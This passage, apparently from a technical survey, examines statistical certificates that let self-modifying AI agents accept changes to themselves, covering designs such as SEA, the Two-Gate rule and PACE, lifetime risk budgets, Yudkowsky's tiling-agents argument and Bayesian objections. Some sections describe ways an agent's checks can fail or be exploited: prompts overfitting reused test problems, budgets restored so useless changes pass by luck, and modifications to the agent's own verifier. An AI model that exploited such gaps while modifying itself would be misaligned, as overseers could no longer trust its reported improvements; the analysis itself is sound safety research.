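An agent that modifies itself can change the distribution of its future samples, which the corollary does not allow. Sengupta tries to deal with this in SEA, a design for language-model agents that keeps the model frozen. The agent can change its harness and how often it uses each of a small set of strategy instructions.

For a change to the harness, SEA runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes an anytime-valid lower bound $L$ on the average gain in reward, and accepts the change if

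$$L - \varepsilon\,W_1 \ge -\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of rewards, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the agent's changes shift its data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is a tolerance. The subtraction makes the test stricter for changes that alter rewards a lot, even if they improve them. If a candidate raises every reward by 0.10, $W_1$ is also 0.10. In general, $W_1$ is at least as large as the average gain, so if $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, the left-hand side cannot be positive. With a positive tolerance, SEA can accept small deteriorations, and these can add up.

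To cover an unlimited number of changes, SEA gives the $k$th test the share

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

Sengupta notes that using 2 in place of $Z$, which might seem the obvious choice, would overspend the budget by 69% without any warning.

Sengupta does not prove that the complete design is safe. The confidence sequences and the budget rule have published proofs, but those proofs do not cover an agent that proposes its own changes and shifts its own data. The correction also requires a known limit on $\varepsilon$. Sengupta therefore leaves open whether the total risk stays within the budget.

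Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In single runs, SEA solved 28 tasks with one model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 for controls in which the added mechanisms did nothing. These runs did not test the certificates for harness changes. Sengupta left that part out to save time, because each decision would have required running two versions of the agent on a batch of tasks.

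### Protecting the tasks that already work

An agent that learns from its failures may fix them at the expense of tasks it used to do well. Cai and colleagues therefore treat failures and successes separately. Let $Z$ now be the incumbent's failure rate, $G$ the part of the change in expected utility that comes from tasks the incumbent fails, and $D$ the average absolute change on tasks it does successfully. Since the candidate can lose at most $D$ on average on the successful tasks,

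$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) \ge G - (1-Z)\,D.$$

Suppose the robot fails on 30% of days. If a candidate's gains on those days add 0.06 to expected utility, and it changes utility on the other days by at most 0.05 on average, then it improves expected utility by at least $0.06 - 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.025$.

Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate rule adopts a candidate if its estimated $G$ is high enough, its estimated $D$ is below a limit $d$, and the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error. If $\Delta_k$ is the guaranteed gain in step $k$ and the failure probabilities of all the steps add up to at most $\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$

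$$V(\pi_{\text{final}}) - V(\pi_{\text{initial}}) \ge \sum_{\text{adopted } k} \Delta_k.$$

This is stronger than the corollary above, which guarantees that utility never decreases but doesn't show how much it increases. It requires the same fixed utility function and distribution of tasks. After each adoption, the agent also needs new reference data, because the new incumbent fails on different tasks.

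The Two-Gate rule cannot approve any candidate once the agent is good enough. If every task is a success or a failure, a candidate can gain at most the failure rate $Z$ by fixing failures. The rule assumes that it may lose as much as $(1-Z)d$ on the other tasks, so for $d = 0.05$ the rule rejects every candidate once the failure rate is below about 4.8%. It rejects even a candidate that fixes half the remaining failures and does no harm. Because $D$ is an absolute change, improvements on tasks the incumbent usually does well also count against a candidate. An alternative rule replaces the limit $d$ with each candidate's measured losses, and can approve improvements even when the failure rate is below 4.8%.

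Under any rule, the worst-case number of candidate runs needed for evaluation rises as the agent improves. When the incumbent's expected utility is $1-u$, a candidate can improve it by at most $u$, so the test has to detect smaller gains as $u$ shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that this number grows at least in proportion to $1/u$. The sample sizes they show to be sufficient grow roughly as $1/u^2$.

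Their experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, shows that a cautious rule may reject many useful changes. Three methods of generating harness changes each produced 96 candidates. In later checks on separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target for improvement, though with wide margins of error. With 48 tasks available, the validation rule approved only 2 of the 288 candidates.

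One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 0.146 from failed tasks, but its lower bound was 0.038, below the target of 0.05. Additional runs later supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the tasks used for checking, so the agent had generated a real improvement but initially lacked the data to certify it.

### Certifying each candidate, or only keeping score

Many self-improving agents keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this greedy rule with a betting test. The agents are language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and another language model proposes changes to their prompts. The betting test runs the current and proposed prompts on the same problems, ignores ties, and stakes half of its betting score on each remaining problem. It accepts the proposed prompt when the betting score reaches 20.

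In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave the agent a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so that each run contained one large known improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the greedy rule made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes showed no improvement when checked on 120 separate problems. The betting test accepted only the one real improvement in each of five runs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points with the betting test and by 54 points on average with the greedy rule, which did badly in some runs.

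In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. The greedy rule still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no improvement in the check. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost nothing overall. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged. These averages come from only three runs per model.

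The betting test could detect only large gains. A candidate needed eight wins without a loss to reach a score of 20, because $1.5^7$ is about 17 and $1.5^8$ is about 26. The set contained 40 problems, so to reach that score in one pass, a candidate had to solve at least 20 percentage points more of them than the incumbent. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, the betting test gained 14 points on average. The greedy rule gained the full 18, although 17% of its changes were harmful.

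PACE guarantees only that each useless candidate passes with probability at most 5%. After 100 useless candidates, the agent could have made five false commitments on average. ZayxShawn argues against a correction for the whole run, because a version with one sometimes missed the real improvement. The results support this for short runs with one large gain and agree with those from Wu and colleagues' synthetic task. They provide little evidence about an agent that modifies itself thousands of times.

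Even the 5% depends on how the agent chooses its candidates. PACE reuses the same 40 problems in every round, so later prompts may fit those problems by chance, as the vote of 1,001 rules fitted the recorded days. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this feedback and relies on the experiments instead. Drawing new problems at random from a larger pool would restore a guarantee for that pool, as in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test.

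The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and workflow in response to failed tasks. It selects among the resulting versions by benchmark score and uses neither proofs nor certificates. Cai and colleagues credit it with substantial gains. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them, so a bad change need not be permanent.

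A self-modifying agent that only has to perform well at the end of its search can retest the version it selects once on fresh tasks, so it does not need to divide its risk budget among all the changes along the way. An agent already in use while it modifies itself cannot wait for that test, because each change it wrongly accepts affects its work until a later version replaces it.

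## Does a fixed lifetime risk budget bring improvement to a halt?

An agent that keeps modifying itself faces a dilemma about how strict its tests should be. Suppose every useless candidate passes with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in earlier tests. After $k$ useless candidates, the probability that the agent has made no false commitment is $(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is one in a million, the probability of at least one false commitment is 63% after a million useless candidates, 99.995% after ten million, and 100% over an endless life.

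A finite lifetime budget prevents this, but it forces the shares towards zero. With a budget of 0.05, at most 50 tests can have a share of 0.001 or more, and at most 50,000 can have a share of one in a million or more. Stricter tests reject more true improvements, so the agent might eventually stop improving.

To avoid an eventual error, the shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, as with $\delta/(k(k+1))$. Shares of $1/(k+1)$ shrink too slowly. If the $k$th useless candidate passes with that probability, the chance of no false commitment after $k$ of them is $1/(k+1)$, which also falls to zero.

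### Fresh errors and shared flaws

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a version of this dilemma to argue for proofs. His 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces a draft paper, based on research with Herreshoff, about agents that approve building successors with the same goals. He writes that the overall risk of catastrophe "should not have a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". That is, each modification should not add a significant chance of disaster, even if all earlier ones went well.

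Yudkowsky says he is not seeking absolute safety. A proof is only as strong as its axioms, but if the axioms are true, each further proof adds no significant risk. He concludes that statistical tests, such as average scores on a set of problems, are unsuitable for modifications that could cause a catastrophe, like a change to code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals. He suggests proof-like reasoning only for certain types of self-modification at some stages of development, and he relies on a computer chip being a highly deterministic environment.

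The argument depends on the difference between new errors at each step and a flaw that all the steps share. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's axioms are false. Modifying the agent doesn't change whether those axioms are true, so the chance is still 1% after a billion modifications. If each modification instead had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63% after 100 modifications.

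A good record is also evidence against a shared flaw, such as false axioms. If false axioms would spoil one modification in a hundred, 1,000 modifications without trouble make it very unlikely that the axioms are false. But the record doesn't help predict whether the next modification will go wrong if errors arise independently in each modification at a known rate.

An agent that samples risks both fresh errors from unlucky draws and shared flaws, such as a wrong simulator or a bug in the verifier. If a shared flaw exists with probability $q$, and all the tests are valid when none exists, the probability of ever making a false commitment is at most $q + \delta$. The risk budget limits only the $\delta$ term. An agent that uses proofs has its own $q$, because its axioms or proof checker may be wrong.

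Yudkowsky's criterion rules out a constant error rate, but shrinking shares of the risk budget seem to meet it, at least for errors about average utility. Very small shares are practical, since by Hoeffding's inequality 1.15 million runs give a margin of 0.01 with a failure probability of $10^{-100}$.

Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger for rare catastrophes. To show that a modification causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in $10^{100}$ uses, an agent would need more than $10^{100}$ runs without one. A small $\delta$ makes the test unlikely to be wrong about the catastrophe rate, but it does not make that rate small. Each modification can again add a new risk that is too small for the test to detect. The Statistical Gödel Machine also does not let the agent change its goals or its verifier based on an ordinary test, so it leaves out the modifications that worry Yudkowsky most.

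### What smaller shares cost in power

The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a true improvement of a given size. Wu and colleagues calculate it for a candidate that wins 55% of paired runs and loses the rest, which is a true gain of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each test may use at most 512 pairs. The betting tests check the score after 32, 128 and 512 pairs, and the mixture splits its starting capital of 1 among six stakes. The lifetime budget $\delta$ is 0.05, and the $k$th test receives $\delta/(k(k+1))$ of it.

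| Test | Failure probability | Betting, stake of 0.2 | Betting, six stakes | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared budget | 0.05 | 28.7% | 25.6% | 73.3% |
| 1st claim | 0.025 | 23.6% | 17.5% | 62.0% |
| 2nd claim | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 8.2% | 44.8% |
| 10th claim | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| 40th claim | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The last column comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test for a given failure probability. Here that test counts the wins among all 512 pairs and accepts the candidate if there are enough. At the tenth claim, it accepts only 14.6% of the time. A better betting strategy could therefore raise the power from 4.6% to at most 14.6%, and the agent needs more pairs to exceed that.

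The candidate must also pass screening on four results, which it does 39% of the time. Its overall chance of adoption is 11.2% without a shared budget and 1.8% at the tenth claim.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many pairs are enough. For a true gain $\mu$, the observed average is at least $\mu - \sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)/n}$ with probability $1-\beta$. The test subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta_k)/n}$ and accepts if the result is above zero. It therefore has a power of at least $1-\beta$ if

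$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\delta_k}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}\right)^2.$$

To certify a gain of 0.02 at the tenth claim with 90% power, the robot needs about 92,000 paired runs. It would still need about 53,000 if it tested every candidate at 5%, so most of the runs are needed because the gain is small.

### Alpha-death and the finite-acceptance proposition

Statisticians often write the failure probability of a test as $\alpha$, and call an agent's remaining risk budget its alpha-wealth. When so little remains that no test within the budget has much chance of accepting anything, the agent has reached alpha-death. It can still test candidates, but will almost never adopt one. Wu and colleagues credit *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) with identifying this decline in power for updates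 to medical software.

Wu and colleagues prove a related result about an infinite series of tests. Let $P_k$ be the actual distribution of the evidence in test $k$, given everything the agent has seen so far. Let $Q_k$ be a distribution the evidence could have if the candidate were no better than the incumbent, and suppose the test passes with probability at most $\delta_k$ under $Q_k$. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio never exceeds a constant $C$, meaning that no evidence $z$ is more than $C$ times as probable under $P_k$ as under $Q_k$. Then the expected number of acceptances over the agent's lifetime, true and false together, is at most $C\delta$.

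The proof takes two steps. Add up the probabilities of all the evidence that would make the test pass:

$$\Pr[\text{test } k \text{ passes} \mid \text{history}] = \sum_{z \text{ passes}} P_k(z) \le C \sum_{z \text{ passes}} Q_k(z) \le C\delta_k.$$

Then take the expectation and add up over all tests:

$$E[\text{number of acceptances}] \le C\,E\Big[\sum_k \delta_k\Big] \le C\delta.$$

The expected number of acceptances is finite, so with probability 1 the agent eventually stops accepting candidates. This holds even if the tests are not independent, but it relies on the shares having a finite sum, since acceptance probabilities can fall to zero and still allow infinitely many acceptances.

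If every observation is $+1$ or $-1$ and a test uses at most $N$ of them, a candidate with gain $g$ can be compared with one that has no effect. A sequence with $w$ wins has the likelihood ratio

$$(1+g)^w(1-g)^{N-w} \le (1+g)^N \le 2^N.$$

The same limit applies to any test that is valid for every distribution of differences between −1 and 1. Under $Q_k$, each pair follows the candidate's true distribution with probability $1/(1+g)$ and is otherwise a total failure (−1). The mean is then zero, and no observation is more than $1+g$ times as likely under the true distribution as under $Q_k$. The proposition therefore covers the delivery robot if the robot caps the number of runs per test.

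The limit is far too high to predict when an agent will stop. With 512 binary observations, $C$ can be $2^{512}$, so a budget of 0.05 allows about $7 \times 10^{152}$ acceptances. Even if every candidate has a gain of exactly 0.10, $C$ is $1.1^{512}$ and the limit is about $8 \times 10^{19}$. But by a normal approximation, an agent that applied the best possible test in the table to an endless supply of these candidates would accept only about 13 in its lifetime, nine of them in the first thousand tests. A cap on the sample size can therefore stop improvement early, although the proposition does not show this.

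The proposition also does not cover an agent that can recognise some improvements without a statistical test. If the agent proves that a candidate is better, it can adopt the candidate without using any of its risk budget. The agent can therefore use both tests and proofs, and can still use proofs after the tests have lost nearly all their power.

### Larger samples keep improvement going

The simplest way to avoid alpha-death is to let the sample size grow. To certify a gain of 0.02 with 90% power, the robot needs about 59,000 pairs at the first claim, 249,000 at the millionth and 335,000 at the billionth. It then accepts each candidate with that gain at least 90% of the time, so it will accept infinitely many if they keep coming, and the lifetime risk is still at most 5%. The time per test no longer has a fixed limit, but even the billionth test takes less than six times as long as the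 first.

If utility lies between 0 and 1, an agent can improve by 0.02 at most 50 times, so the supply of such candidates is limited. Further improvements have to be smaller, which raises the number of pairs needed far more than the shrinking shares of the risk budget do. Suppose each commitment removes a tenth of the gap between the agent's expected utility and 1. After 50 commitments, the next gain is only 1/194 of the first, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 38,000 times as many pairs. Going from the first share of the budget to the fiftieth only doubles the number of pairs. A bound that benefits from the falling variance may need far fewer pairs than Hoeffding's, but Cai and colleagues' lower limit on the amount of evaluation required still rises as the gap closes.

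An agent can also stall because it has stopped generating improvements. Cai and colleagues define reachability as the probability that one attempt produces a modification good enough to qualify. If reachability is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 candidates contains a qualified one less than 10% of the time, and no change to the tests can raise the chance of adopting one above that. They propose estimating reachability with extra attempts and evaluation data, then comparing it with the adoption record. If the agent often generates qualified candidates but rarely adopts them, larger samples or a larger budget should help.

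### Limiting the share of false commitments

An agent can also allow some false commitments but limit their proportion. It can do this by controlling the online false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false acceptances among all acceptances in a continuing series of tests. Feng and colleagues note that this rate matters to companies that test many hypotheses over a long period. In the usual methods, called alpha-investing, the agent uses part of an error budget called alpha-wealth on each test and regains some whenever it accepts a candidate.

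A simple version shows how this works. Let $R_k$ be the number of commitments in the first $k$ tests and $F_k$ the number of false ones. Before each test, the agent chooses $\delta_k$ so that all the shares spent so far, including the new one, add up to at most $\delta$ times the number of earlier commitments, or $\delta$ if there have been none. If the tests are conditionally valid,

$$E[F_k] \le E\Big[\sum_{j \le k}\delta_j\Big] \le \delta\,E\big[\max(R_k, 1)\big].$$

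With $\delta = 0.05$, the expected number of false commitments is therefore at most about a twentieth of the expected number of commitments. (The false discovery rate itself is the expected value of the ratio $F_k/\max(R_k,1)$, and limiting it requires further assumptions about the tests.)

Each commitment adds 0.05 to the total failure probability the agent may allocate to its tests. If one test in 20 succeeds, the agent can use a failure probability of 0.0025 in every test indefinitely. Certifying a gain of 0.02 with 90% power then takes about 79,000 pairs, however many tests came before.

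But the agent will probably make a false commitment eventually. After 1,000 commitments, it could have made 50 false ones, and its expected utility can now decrease. An agent can also accumulate alpha-wealth from easy early improvements and spend it carelessly later. After 100 commitments it may have nearly 5 units, enough to test almost 100 useless candidates at 5% each and adopt about five of them. Alpha-death is also still possible, because the agent earns nothing during a long period without a success and must shrink its shares again.

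Feng and colleagues had to adapt these methods substantially for medical software. Wu and colleagues point out that, over an unlimited period, Feng's limit on the number of bad approvals also bounds the probability of making even one. That limit therefore still requires shrinking shares of the risk budget.

### Restoring the budget after a reversal

Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the risk budget does not preserve the original lifetime guarantee without a separate argument. Suppose the robot restarts its budget of 0.05 every year because it can undo a false commitment by reinstalling the previous version. Its tests stay powerful, and it makes at most one false commitment every 20 years on average. But over 100 years, the probability of at least one reaches 99.4% if the robot runs the full 5% risk each year and the years are independent.

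A limit on how long errors last can replace the fixed lifetime budget. If the robot detects and reverses every false commitment within 30 days, it spends at most 1.5 days a year on average running a version it should not have adopted. The robot has to keep the earlier version and regularly compare it with the current one. These comparisons need samples and can also fail. A change with no effect might never be detected, but it would do no harm.

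Wu and colleagues note that reinstalling the old version does not always recover the resources the agent has spent or the opportunities it would have had on another path. The robot can restore its previous route planner, but this does not heal a pedestrian it hit while using the new one. It also cannot rely on reverting if the error has damaged the code that detects errors.

Restoring budget after every rejection would be worse. Testing a candidate uses up some of the risk budget even if the candidate is rejected, because it could have passed by luck. An agent that restored the budget each time could keep testing useless candidates, each at a 5% risk of error, until one passed.

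### Weighting errors by their cost

The lifetime budget treats a useless change like a harmful one, although in Wu and colleagues' synthetic task nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless. A betting test is already much less likely to accept a harmful candidate. Suppose a candidate wins 45% of pairs and loses 55%, so that it lowers utility by 0.10, and the robot uses a stake of 0.2. The expected square of the factor by which one pair multiplies the score is

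$$0.45 \times 1.2^2 + 0.55 \times 0.8^2 = 1.$$

The squared score is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the score reaches $1/\delta_k$ with probability at most $\delta_k^2$. At $\delta_k = 0.05$, this harmful candidate passes at most 0.25% of the time, while a candidate with no effect may pass up to 5% of the time.

The agent can also limit $\sum_k c_k\delta_k$ instead of $\sum_k \delta_k$, where $c_k$ is the most by which candidate $k$ could lower expected utility. This sum bounds the expected loss from false commitments. For example, a change that affects the robot only on snowy days, which are one day in a hundred, can lower its expected utility by at most 0.01. If the robot limits its total expected loss to 0.05, it can test 100 such changes at 5% each, rather than the one it could test under the ordinary budget.

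A constant failure probability still uses up this budget eventually, unless the possible losses shrink or the agent gives less weight to later ones. The agent also loses its small upper bound on the probability of ever making a false commitment, and it must know $c_k$ before the test. The robot could work out $c_k$ for a change to how it handles snow, but not for a change to the code that measures utility, because every later test would depend on that code.

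## Should an expected-utility maximiser want such a certificate, and what should it pay?

An agent that maximises expected utility acts on its credences, which are its degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The failure probability $\delta$ describes the rule before any runs and is not a credence, but the agent has to act after seeing the results. A Bayesian, who updates prior credences on the evidence, can therefore object that $\delta$ is the wrong number to act on.

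### The Bayesian objection

The robot in the earlier example guesses which of two bridges is open, but a coin flip decides, so no policy can beat 0.5. The robot simulates 1,000 days and computes Hoeffding's bound at $\delta = 0.01$, with a margin of 0.048. In about one in 750 such simulations, it will guess right on at least 548 days and get a lower bound above 0.5. If it knows about the coin, it will know the bound is false, like the robot that rolled a 20.

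That robot can cap its bounds at 0.5. Less certain knowledge is harder to build into a certificate. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 candidates lower expected utility by 0.01 and the other raises it by 0.05. A test passes each bad candidate with probability 1% and each good one with probability 90%. Of the candidates that pass, 92% are bad, and adopting a candidate that passes lowers expected utility by 0.005 on average. An expected-utility maximiser that knew these proportions would reject every candidate, including those that had passed a valid test at $\delta = 0.01$.

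### What the guarantee is good for

The 92% figure depends on knowing how rare good candidates are. An agent that wrongly assumed half of them were good would calculate about 1% instead. A certificate doesn't need such an assumption. In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) study upper bounds on loss, which are lower bounds on utility with the sign reversed. They require the limit on the error rate to hold for every data distribution the model allows. The limit then also holds on average under any prior over those distributions, so before sampling, every Bayesian who accepts the model should assign a probability of at most $\delta$ to the bound being false.

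This limits how often the agent can end up distrusting its own bound. After sampling, its credence that the bound is false averages at most $\delta$ over all possible results. By Markov's inequality, that credence reaches $t$ with probability at most $\delta/t$. For a credence of 92%, the limit is 1.09%, which is almost exactly how often a candidate passes in the example.

Agents with different priors can also use the same certificate. In Andrews and Chen's model, an analyst recommends an action with a certificate, and a decision-maker who knows little about the data decides whether to take that action. As long as the certificates are valid, the analyst doesn't need to be skilled or share the decision-maker's goals. Similarly, a self-modifying agent can give a certificate to its successor, which may have different priors but can rerun the same simulation from the recorded seeds. The successor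 also needs a record of every test the agent opened, because otherwise the agent could have kept only the tests that passed by luck.

Andrews and Chen suggest that the analyst could back a certificate by selling insurance that costs $\delta$ and pays 1 unit if the bound is false. If the certificate is valid, the analyst does not expect to lose money. But the customer has to buy before seeing the data. The Bayesian objection applies again once the bridge-guessing robot has reported a bound above 0.5, because anyone who knows about the coin would then pay 0.01 for a certain payout of 1.

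A third reason to use certificates is that the agent may be unable to compute its posterior (the credences it should have after updating), whereas Hoeffding's bound requires only the average and the number of runs. This reason doesn't apply to success-or-failure runs, because a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives an expected success rate of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ runs. But the posterior for a model of a whole town can be much harder to compute. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, calculates that an agent with credences about only 50 independent yes-or-no facts has to deal with $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Shortcuts exist, but the textbook notes that exact updating usually remains intractable.

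### Logical induction

Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns credences to mathematical statements for agents that cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. It treats each credence as a price between 0 and 1 and revises the prices as a theorem prover produces more proofs. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices of provable statements therefore approach 1. If no efficient strategy can predict the distant digits of $\pi$, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for digits that the algorithm has not yet had time to compute.

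Such an algorithm could give a credence to a single unproved conjecture, for which sampling is no use. But it is far too slow to run in practice, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. They allow any finite number of mistakes, so after 1,000 rounds there is no known bound on how often statements given a credence of 0.99 turn out to be false. A certificate has a stated error rate after 1,000 runs, though only for quantities that the agent can sample.

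### When the certificate and the posterior favour different policies

Suppose policy A succeeds in 7,000 of 10,000 runs and policy B in 148 of 200, so their averages are 0.70 and 0.74. At $\delta = 0.01$, Hoeffding's margins are 0.015 and 0.107, and the lower bounds are about 0.685 and 0.633. An agent that maximises its certified lower bound therefore picks A. An expected-utility maximiser with a flat prior on each success rate picks B, because the posterior means are 0.700 for A and 0.738 for B. Under that prior, the probability that B is better is about 88%.

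A's higher lower bound shows only that the agent can certify a higher minimum expected utility by adopting A, not that A is better than B. If A had averaged 0.65, its bound would still be slightly above B's, even though B would be better with a probability above 99% under a flat prior. A rule that compares lower bounds favours whatever the agent has tested most, which is usually the incumbent.

The Bayesian answer also depends on the prior. If the robot knows that planners of this kind have success rates around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03, B's result looks partly lucky. A normal approximation gives posterior means of 0.698 for A and 0.668 for B, so the robot prefers A. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the means are 0.699 and 0.701, so it narrowly prefers B.

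Andrews and Chen found a real case of this kind when they compared methods for choosing a language model to answer users' queries. They used scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between pairs of answers, and subtracted a penalty for price. Among non-proprietary models, GLM 5.3 had a higher estimate than Mimo 2.5 but a much larger standard error, so the methods that maximise a lower bound selected Mimo 2.5. When the price penalty was halved, every method selected GLM 5.3, and when it was doubled, every method selected Mimo 2.5.

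This kind of caution is a mistake when the prior is trustworthy and the agent makes many small choices. If the flat prior is right, an agent that faces the choice between A and B 1,000 times, with new policies each time, gives up about 38 units of utility by always choosing A, even after counting the times when B would have been worse.

### The optimizer's curse

The flat prior would mislead the robot if B had come from a search through many similar planners. If thirty planners each had a true success rate of 0.68 and were each run 200 times, the best average would typically be about 0.75. An average of 0.74 would then be no evidence that B is good, and A would be the better choice.

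Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because it tends to pick options whose value it has overestimated. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the highest true value.

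The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three equally good options and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about two standard deviations with thirty. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler first reported too large a reduction because their simulation contained an error. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their correction (2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, although the agent picks the best option 73% of the time.

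In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the agent models how true values vary across options, uses this to pull each estimate towards the typical value, and ranks the options by their posterior means. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post that looks back at the paper, classes this as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. An agent with a good prior therefore needs no certificate to avoid the curse. But an agent using the flat prior that favoured B evaluates each policy on its own, and so ignores what it could learn about B from the other planners.

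A certificate corrected for the number of options limits the probability of an inflated claim without requiring a model of how the options vary. But it may not change which option the agent chooses. If every option has had the same number of runs, Hoeffding's margin is the same for all of them, so the option with the highest average also has the highest bound. Which correction matters depends on what the agent needs to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the winning estimate and the winner's own true value from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. An agent deciding whether the winner beats a known incumbent needs to consider the first gap.

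The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment below *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of ten boxes of coins. One is labelled 50, with an average error of less than one coin, and the other nine have labels that can be wrong by up to 19. The highest noisy label is 60, but all nine of those boxes contain 45 coins. A rule that subtracts a margin for noise picks the box with about 50, and so does a Bayesian who suspects that the noisy boxes hold similar numbers of coins.

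### Translating δ into utility

An expected-utility maximiser can also value a certificate by the losses it prevents. Suppose the agent adopts a policy only if its lower bound $L$ is at least $c$, and utility is never below 0. If the bound is true, $V(\pi) \ge L \ge c$ and there is no shortfall. If it is false, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, the shortfall is at most $c$. So

$$E\big[Q\,\max(c - V(\pi),\,0)\big] \le \delta c,$$

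where $Q$ is 1 if the agent adopts the policy and 0 otherwise. With $c = 0.70$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the expected shortfall is at most 0.007. If the alternative is an incumbent with a known expected utility of $c$, the agent's expected utility is at least $c - \delta c$, or 0.693. Andrews and Chen prove the equivalent result for losses between 0 and 1.

The result holds under every prior because it holds for every possible value of $V(\pi)$. It protects the agent against loss but does not guarantee a gain, and even a worthless certificate satisfies it. If the certificates are often well above $c$, a second bound from Andrews and Chen is more informative. It states that the agent's expected utility is at least $E[\max(L, c)] - \delta$. If half of all candidates get $L = 0.80$ and the agent otherwise keeps its incumbent at 0.70, this bound is 0.74.

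The shortfall bound also gives a limit on what a smaller $\delta$ is worth. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the bound on the expected shortfall by 0.0063. With a margin of 0.01, this reduction takes about 11,500 more runs, so if the agent gains only this protection, it should give up at most about $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ of utility per run. The calculation changes greatly when utility can be very negative. If the floor is −1,000,000, the shortfall bound at $\delta = 0.01$ is about 10,000.

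An agent can also combine its prior with the certificate. Andrews and Chen consider one that gives some weight to expected utility under its prior and the rest to the worst case that valid certificates allow. Suppose the incumbent is worth 0.70, and the agent's prior alone would lead it to adopt any policy with $L$ above 0.60. If a higher certificate always makes the agent expect at least as much from a policy, the best rule based only on $L$ may be never to adopt anything. Otherwise it is to adopt when $L \ge 0.70$, refuse when $L \le 0.60$, and in between adopt with probability

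$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{k}{0.70 - L}\right),$$

where $k$ shrinks as the agent gives more weight to the worst case. With $k = 0.035$, it would adopt policy B, whose bound is 0.633, about 52% of the time.

### When another run is worth its cost

The statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian quote and criticise this definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the idea more precise in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does the computation and continues optimally, minus the utility lost by doing all this computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act.

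A simulated run has positive value only if it might help to change the choice. With the flat prior, the robot already prefers B to A, and if it could learn both success rates exactly, it would expect to gain only 0.0017 per day of use. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the expected number of runs under the best stopping rule is at most this value of perfect information divided by the cost of a run. At a cost of $10^{-5}$ per run, a robot that will use the policy for one day should therefore make at most about 170 more runs on average. Raising B's certificate to the level of A's would take about 560 runs if B's average stayed the same, and they would cost 0.0056, over three times the value of perfect information. If the robot will use the policy for 1,000 days, perfect information is worth 1.7, far more than the cost of the 560 runs.

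Sometimes there is also a firm limit on the number of runs. Suppose the incumbent has a known success rate $\lambda$, and the agent has a flat prior on the candidate's. One more run is most valuable when the candidate's posterior mean is also $\lambda$. After $n$ runs, a success then has probability $\lambda$ and raises the mean by $(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, so the run is worth at most

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n+3}.$$

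Once this is no more than the cost $\kappa$ of a run, no later run can be worth its cost either, and Hay and colleagues prove that no series of runs can then be worthwhile. The agent should therefore make at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/\kappa - 3$ runs, which is 2,097 for $\lambda = 0.70$ and $\kappa = 10^{-4}$. A Hoeffding margin of 0.01 at $\delta = 0.01$ takes 23,000 runs, which would cost 2.3 on a scale where the highest possible utility is 1.

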